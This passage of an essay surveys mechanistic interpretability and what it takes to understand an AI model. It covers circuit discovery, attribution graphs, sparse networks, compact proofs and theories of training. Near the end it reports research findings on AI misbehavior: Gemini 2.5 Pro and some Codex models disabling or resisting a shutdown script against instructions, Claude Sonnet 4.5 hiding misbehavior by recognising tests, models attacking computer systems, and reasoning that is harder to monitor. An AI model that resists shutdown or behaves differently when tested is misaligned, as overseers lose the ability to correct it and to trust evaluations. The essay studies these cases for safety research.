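Part of this variation is legitimate, because different methods test for different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, so the circuit must include whatever makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word. Replacing the output with its average over contrasting sentences leaves that part in place, since a name comes next in those sentences too. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, the method determines which contrast is being explained, either "why a name and not a verb?" or "why Mary and not John?" A circuit can be complete for one of these questions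 and incomplete for the other.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the method used to test it. They studied tiny networks built to run known programs. In one, a connection carried only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, but swapping in its activation from another input doesn't. When the researchers used the same method to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search programs found it perfectly. But differences between methods can't explain why a single method gives such different scores for similar sentences.

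The circuit that a search finds can also depend on the choice of prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that just paraphrasing the prompts can lead an automatic search to a markedly different circuit, and aims to guarantee that the circuit stays stable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees of faithfulness, because most search programs use shortcuts that provide none, and a small change in the input may make a circuit unfaithful. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard, so some shortcuts are unavoidable.

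Automatic search has also become more general. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single program to find circuits for twelve behaviors of GPT-2 small by removing connections step by step. The program also recovered known circuits for behaviors it was not trained on. A separate search for each behavior still finds smaller circuits with less computation.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large component with many roles, and single units are often no easier to interpret. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have units. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a replacement for the blocks of ordinary units in a language model and left the attention heads as they were (*Circuit Tracing*, March 2025). The replacement consists of "features", up to 30 million of them for the model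 Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training rewards accurate imitation of the original blocks and penalizes feature activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each word. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept.

The version with features imitates the original model imperfectly. In a smaller test model, it chose the same next word as the original on only half of a set of prompts that the researchers had selected to exclude easy cases. For each prompt they study, they therefore hold attention at its original values and add "error nodes", which correct the differences so that the output exactly matches the original model's.

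An attribution graph shows how this corrected version produces one word. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible outputs. An arrow's strength is the activation of its starting node multiplied by the weight of the connection, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output.

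Error nodes have no interpretation, so two scores measure how much the graph depends on them:

- **Completeness** is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and words rather than from error nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt, without ending at an error node.

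One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Replacement is the stricter score because gaps accumulate along a path. If features and words supplied 80 percent of the input at every step, they would account for only 64 percent over two steps.

Smaller graphs are less complete. For another prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, which fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes and 0.58 when it was cut to 27.

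A graph can also have a high completeness score and still omit the most important step, because the scores take attention as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model had singled out 1945, because that happened in the attention heads.

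The features may also produce the right output by different steps from the original model's. To check, the researchers made the same changes to both versions. The effects were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it with experiments on that model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads directly from Dallas to Austin. If the model uses the intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. When the researchers suppressed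 the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This resembles predicting what the box of switches would do with a different relay.

Such successes are the exception. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got "satisfying insight" from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough because they decided what counted as satisfying. They add that the published examples are a biased sample and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

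### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network that is easier to understand from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

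The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Switching off everything outside a circuit left the model's performance on the task intact, while switching off only the circuit severely damaged it.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and Gao and colleagues could draw all of it. One unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

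Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation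 mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other kind. This is a promising but preliminary result about one small model.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted one by one, far more than in ordinary models. So when single weights are meaningless, it is partly because of how people usually train networks.

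### Many explanations of one small network

In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms. One reason for stricter standards is that incompatible explanations can pass the existing tests.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behavior perfectly.

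The researchers then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate. This can go wrong because the gate depends on which activations we count as "true". Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes "or". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "and". The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

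Starting from the algorithm didn't single out one explanation. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". To test whether a network uses a given algorithm, researchers pick the units that supposedly hold an intermediate result, replace their activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

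As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

A pragmatist can reply that explanations needn't be unique if they let people predict and control the network. Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. The pragmatist's reply is good as long as the explanations give the same answer to the question someone is asking. If they disagree about which unit matters, an engineer who wants to repair the network has to choose between them.

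Stricter tests might also reduce the number of candidate explanations. The 85 circuits only had to reproduce the network's output, which Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. Their completeness criterion would probably exclude many of the 85, because a circuit that omits a working alternative should behave differently from the network when the same parts are turned off in both. But this wouldn't determine which logic gate a unit computes, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity never singled out one candidate.

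The problem could also be limited to toy networks. Training a network on more tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because less of the network was idle. A language model has many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but reasonably ask anyone who relies on it to show that the problem disappears in large models.

### When the translation does the work

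Matching an algorithm to a network requires a map between the algorithm's intermediate results and the network's activations. In the simplest case, each result corresponds to its own group of units. Most researchers allow more complex maps but require them to be linear, meaning that they only compute weighted sums of activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without this restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can carry out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. It can identify the input from its activations, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and translate the result into activations that produce the required output.

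The effect also appeared in experiments. Sutter and colleagues matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for the task about Mary and John. The match passed every test in which the researchers exchanged activations.

The proof doesn't work for linear maps, so one response is to allow only those. But there is good evidence that networks encode some information in nonlinear ways, and a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

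The paper's results suggest a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map is therefore informative even when the match itself isn't, and researchers can compare how complex a map a trained network and a random one each need. If both need equally complex maps, the match is no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

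People can also judge an explanation by what it lets them prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

All of them worked in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

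There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A program can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them, which requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network can prove a guarantee with less work. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, the proof can assume the least favorable order and skip the others. A proof can also check only the inputs with at most three different numbers and use those results to draw conclusions about the rest.

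| Method of proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's parts separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use how the parts work | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee gets weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The faithfulness scores depended on an arbitrary choice, since researchers who switch off part of a network must decide whether to replace its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. A proof avoids this choice by assuming whichever value harms accuracy most, so its guarantee holds for all of them.

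Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof methods and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network. When the explanation matched the network more closely, a proof of a given length gave a better guarantee of the network's accuracy. This fits Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is compression, with the advantage that the gain can be measured. Running every input through the network is like consulting the chess tablebase, because it establishes how accurate the network is but not why.

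*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a model, because the length of the proof reflects how simple the explanation is and the strength of the proof's guarantee reflects how accurate it is. Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) continued this line of work.

The main obstacle to using this kind of proof on large models is noise. Trained networks contain small irregularities that fit no explanation. In practice these mostly cancel out or do little harm, but a proof that can't show this must assume they all push towards the wrong answer. Even with one attention head, a cruder treatment of the noise reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003 percent, far below the 1.6 percent expected from guessing. The worst case grows as the noise passes through more parts, and a large language model has many more parts than these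 networks.

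## How much of a large model must be explained for it to be understood

Researchers can measure everything that happens inside a language model. They can also repeat its training and change any part of it, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Nobody can do this with a brain. Yet the paper calls the field "pre-paradigmatic" because it has many intriguing results but little agreement on a framework for them. An experiment on a computer chip shows that people can have complete data about a system and still not understand it.

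### A chip with every transistor known

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Atari game console. Engineers had already photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors. A simulation based on this map runs video games and records the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors.

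A chip has the advantage that people already know what a good explanation of it looks like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. A circuit of logic gates does the adding, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students learn all this, so it is easy to check whether a method finds any of it.

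Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording jammed the chip's transistors in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game needed in order to start and the others didn't. Someone who knew nothing about chips might conclude instead that a few of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

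The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although their function was not directly related to brightness. Average activity across regions of the chip had rhythms like those of a brain, but they were a by-product of the computation. A test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A method that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Several of these findings are true, but nobody could have combined them into an account of how the chip fetches and executes instructions.

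*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* uses the study to question whether people can infer the processes behind a behavior by examining the processor. Jonas and Kording are more hopeful because they blame the methods. Starting a video game involves many kinds of computation at once, so jamming transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. The researchers could also have searched for an adder if they had known that chips contain them. Interpretability researchers already narrow the task when they look for the circuit behind one specific behavior. Knowing which components to search for is harder, because engineers designed the chip in named modules, whereas nobody knows in advance what a trained network contains.

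Complete data may not be necessary either. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) asks which measurements would have been just enough to understand an artificial network. One example network has 5,000 units, but their connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers describe its state at any moment. Researchers disagree about how much detail they could skip in a language model, and about what they should try to explain.

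### Explaining nearly everything

Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the work on networks with few connections, thinks the field should still aim to understand networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares this to using a proper debugger. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program learns a little from each run and may get a misleading picture. A debugger lets her watch the program run, and she often discovers several wrong assumptions at once.

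His main argument is that knowing why a method makes models behave well matters more than how well it performs today, because future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones. If nobody knows why the method works, it may stop working without warning. Developers who do know are more likely to foresee which changes would break it.

Gao has no exact definition of full understanding, but thinks researchers can measure their progress towards it. For example, they can write down when each feature of a network should be active, replace the feature's real activations with the ones this explanation predicts, and measure how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

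The circuit for the sentences about Mary and John contains whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the blocks of ordinary units unexplained. In the sparse models, behaviors of similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and units, and a person can often understand the circuit fully in a day. However, these are small models that Gao's team trained for the purpose. Gao next wants to build an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which he hopes would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

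A commenter on the post objects that a person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Considering one question at a time doesn't help, because a perfect answer to any question has to establish that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the result. The backup heads in GPT-2 show that this worry is realistic. The commenter also doubts that answers that are only well supported would differ much from what less ambitious methods offer.

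Another commenter replies that ambitious methods could still achieve more, because developers who understood a problem could correct its cause. If developers instead use a warning signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, they encourage models in which the problem no longer triggers the signal.

The objection is right about perfect answers, but people rarely need those to understand something. An engineer understands the 6502 without thinking about thousands of transistors at once because she can treat an adder as a unit that adds. Gao's program depends on trained networks containing parts that people can treat in the same way. The sparse models show that networks can have such parts when training favors them, but it is much less clear that ordinary large models do.

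*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to this debate, proposes leaving the detail to an AI assistant. Developers would train the assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a model's internal structure, such as predicting the model's behavior from its activations. In one version, an encoder reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, and a separate decoder answers people's questions using only that list.

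People would not understand the model if the assistant only gave them correct predictions. They would be like the operator of the box with ten switches, who could look up in a book when the lamp would light. To understand the model, they would need reasons they could follow and test. The proposal goes some way towards this, since the assistant would be rewarded for how well people perform with its help.

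### Partial accounts that pass practical tests

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal it once shared with Gao. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features much like those in attribution graphs. The features came to reproduce the activations more accurately, though still imperfectly, but the team couldn't tell what this improvement allowed them to do. When they tried the features on practical tasks, the results were often disappointing. For instance, they expected a classifier built from a few features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

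They now advise researchers to choose a task in which success would be real evidence of progress, and to try the simplest methods first. Their best example is the work of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehavior in Anthropic's tests for misalignment had dropped to zero, largely because the model had become good at recognizing tests. The team compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The team was able to show that the original result was misleading while knowing very little about how the model recognized tests.

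One can object that this is control and not understanding. Nanda and colleagues agree that the example doesn't count as interpretability in their sense of the word. They also note that the direction might have included concepts related to misbehavior, in which case subtracting it would have caused the bad behavior instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but if they understood the mechanism, they would know whether it did.

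Some argue that a practical task can test understanding directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal had to find it. A team can also predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a behavior, then try it.

The DeepMind team tested an explanation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior without examining its weights. The model was solving a series of math problems and learned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they added an instruction that shutdown came before everything else, the model always complied, as their explanation predicted. But Palisade, another research group, later found that some of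 OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the added instruction. An explanation that works for one model may not hold for another, which is Gao's main concern.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a different objection, that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should work this way, but expect too many to choose it because they enjoy it. This dispute is more about how to divide up the work than about what it takes to understand a model.

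Some researchers suspect that a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behavior, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help its performance. If so, a small part of the mechanism could explain much of what the network does, while the rest would take far more work to explain and might never become clear.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that his team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of networks. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at several levels of abstraction. One reason is that the company needs to investigate real incidents, such as models attacking other people's computer systems, and wants to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Another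 is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's.

This trend makes it harder to start with the simplest methods, such as reading a model's reasoning, which is how the DeepMind team explained Gemini's behavior. The less of its reasoning a model writes down, the more investigators need to know about its internal workings, even for practical purposes.

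Shone and Dunlap (2026) show what partial knowledge of a model's workings can achieve. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they picked out individual units of language models by what activates them and what they add to the output. The units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous facts about hacking, and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The second result is closer to an explanation, because developers can learn from it that the knowledge might come back.

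### Explaining the training instead of the weights

A programmer can use fewer than a hundred lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. It may be easier to understand how training shapes networks than what it has produced in any one of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a theory of the training process is emerging, and calls it "learning mechanics".

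Their argument starts from the fact that nothing about training is hidden. Developers know the network's design, the examples and the measure of error. They also know the rule for changing the parameters, which in its basic form is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

Here θₜ is all the parameters after t updates, L is the error, ∇L is how fast the error rises as each parameter increases, and η sets the step size. The difficulty is that so many parameters interact. Physicists face the same difficulty with the molecules of a gas and deal with it by describing averages such as pressure and temperature. Simon and colleagues likewise look for laws about overall quantities, such as how a model's error falls as developers add data or computing power.

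Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly. The smallest interesting case multiplies its input x by two weights to give w₁w₂x. If it has to learn to return its input unchanged, the product u = w₁w₂ should become 1, and we can use (1 − u)²/2 as the error. Gradient descent with learning rate η then adds η(1 − u)w₂ to w₁ and η(1 − u)w₁ to w₂. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and each small update raises u by about 2ηu(1 − u).

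While u is tiny, each update increases it only slightly. If η is 0.01 and u starts at 0.0001, u takes about 350 updates to reach 0.1, but only about 220 more to reach 0.9. If u starts at 0.00000001, it takes more than 800 updates to reach 0.1, and then the same 220 or so to reach 0.9. A network with a single weight has no such delay, because its error falls fastest at the beginning. The small early increases explain why a network can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly, and this explanation doesn't require interpreting any weight.

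Large networks can also change suddenly during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes one example, called grokking, in which a network first seems only to memorize its training examples, then abruptly becomes good at new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, by measures such as the minimum description length that Wilkenfeld used to define understanding. The two-weight network can't memorize anything, so it is too simple to explain grokking, but a theory of training should be able to explain it.

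One objection is that knowing how a system came about may not explain what it does, as with the chess tablebase. Someone could know the laws of training and still not know why a bank's model rejected a particular applicant. Laws about averages also explain little about rare failures, which are often what worries people most.

Simon and colleagues reply that a theory that described everything would be as useless as a map as large as the world. They leave individual mechanisms to interpretability research, which they compare to biology, and they compare their own theory to physics. This division of labor seems sensible. Unlike an account of one model's weights, a general law of training would also apply to models that nobody has built yet. So far this is mostly a hope. Simon and colleagues admit that developers still find their training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory has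 little influence on daily practice.

### Learning from a model that nobody understands

Scientists often want to understand the world rather than the model. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that they can use a model to do this even if it is a black box. In her view, "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about, limits their understanding.

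One of her examples is a network that recognizes skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to what they understand. Another network was supposed to tell people's sexual orientation from their faces. Its success doesn't help anyone understand sexual orientation, because there is little independent evidence that faces and orientation are really connected, and the network may have relied on something else, such as how people present themselves in photographs. The two networks are about equally opaque, so opacity can't explain the difference.

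In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that Sullivan is right only about a weak kind of understanding. A stronger kind requires an explanation of the phenomenon, and they think our poor understanding of networks limits how much of it we can gain from them. A doctor who relies on the skin cancer network may learn that a photograph contains enough information for a diagnosis, but not which aspects of the mole matter or why.

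Sullivan's side can cite cases where people found the explanation outside the network. Chess masters, for example, worked out why AlphaZero's pawn pushes were strong without understanding its parameters, because they could examine the positions themselves. But when the network is the only source of evidence about which details matter, Räz and Beisbart have the better argument.

### Criteria for a good explanation

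In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose that any explanation of a network's inner workings must describe causes and mechanisms that are really in the model, and must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could prove it wrong. By this standard, "these units help with grammar" is a poor explanation until someone says what should happen when the units are switched off.

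Many explanations can pass that test, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a list of virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science in *Evaluating Explanations*. Bayesians judge an explanation by how probable it makes the evidence and how probable the explanation was to begin with. Followers of Thomas Kuhn value accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, among other things. The physicist David Deutsch wants explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing a detail would ruin them. Philosophers in the fourth tradition, which goes back to Hempel, look for general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers should pay more attention to simplicity and to explanations that unify many cases.

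Deutsch's criterion, that a good explanation is hard to vary, is useful for the small "exclusive or" network. The network's units could be read as different logic gates, and a description that is so easy to vary explains little. The criterion doesn't determine which description is correct, though, and the virtues of an explanation can conflict, since the simplest account of a network is rarely the most accurate.

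*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), by Iwan Williams and colleagues, focuses more on the concepts researchers use to build explanations than on scoring the finished explanations. If researchers don't agree on what counts as a part of a network, they can't agree on whether an explanation leaves any parts out. Philosophers of mechanisms usually say that the right parts depend on the phenomenon one wants to explain. That would allow one researcher to divide a network into attention heads and another to divide it into features, as long as each says what the division is meant to explain.

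### Which tests each approach could pass

The table shows which of the four practical tests of understanding people could pass if each approach achieved its goal.

| Approach | Predicting new cases | Foreseeing the effect of changes | Transfer to similar systems | Stating reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete mechanisms | Yes, if the calculation is short enough | Yes | Where models share mechanisms | Yes, if people can follow them |
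| Partial accounts | For the behavior studied | For changes like those tested | Only after testing again | Sometimes, since control may be enough for the task |
| Laws of training | Averages, but seldom single outputs | For changes to the training | Yes | For general patterns |
| Learning about the world from a model | About the world, not the model | No | No | About the world, if other evidence supplies them |

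No approach has achieved its goal yet for a large model. Partial accounts have the most successes so far, partly because they promise less.

How much of a model people need to explain also depends on the claim they want to support. The DeepMind team had to find one cause of Gemini's resistance to shutdown, and a short hypothesis and a single change to the prompt were enough. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because such a goal could depend on any part of the network, including parts nobody has explained.
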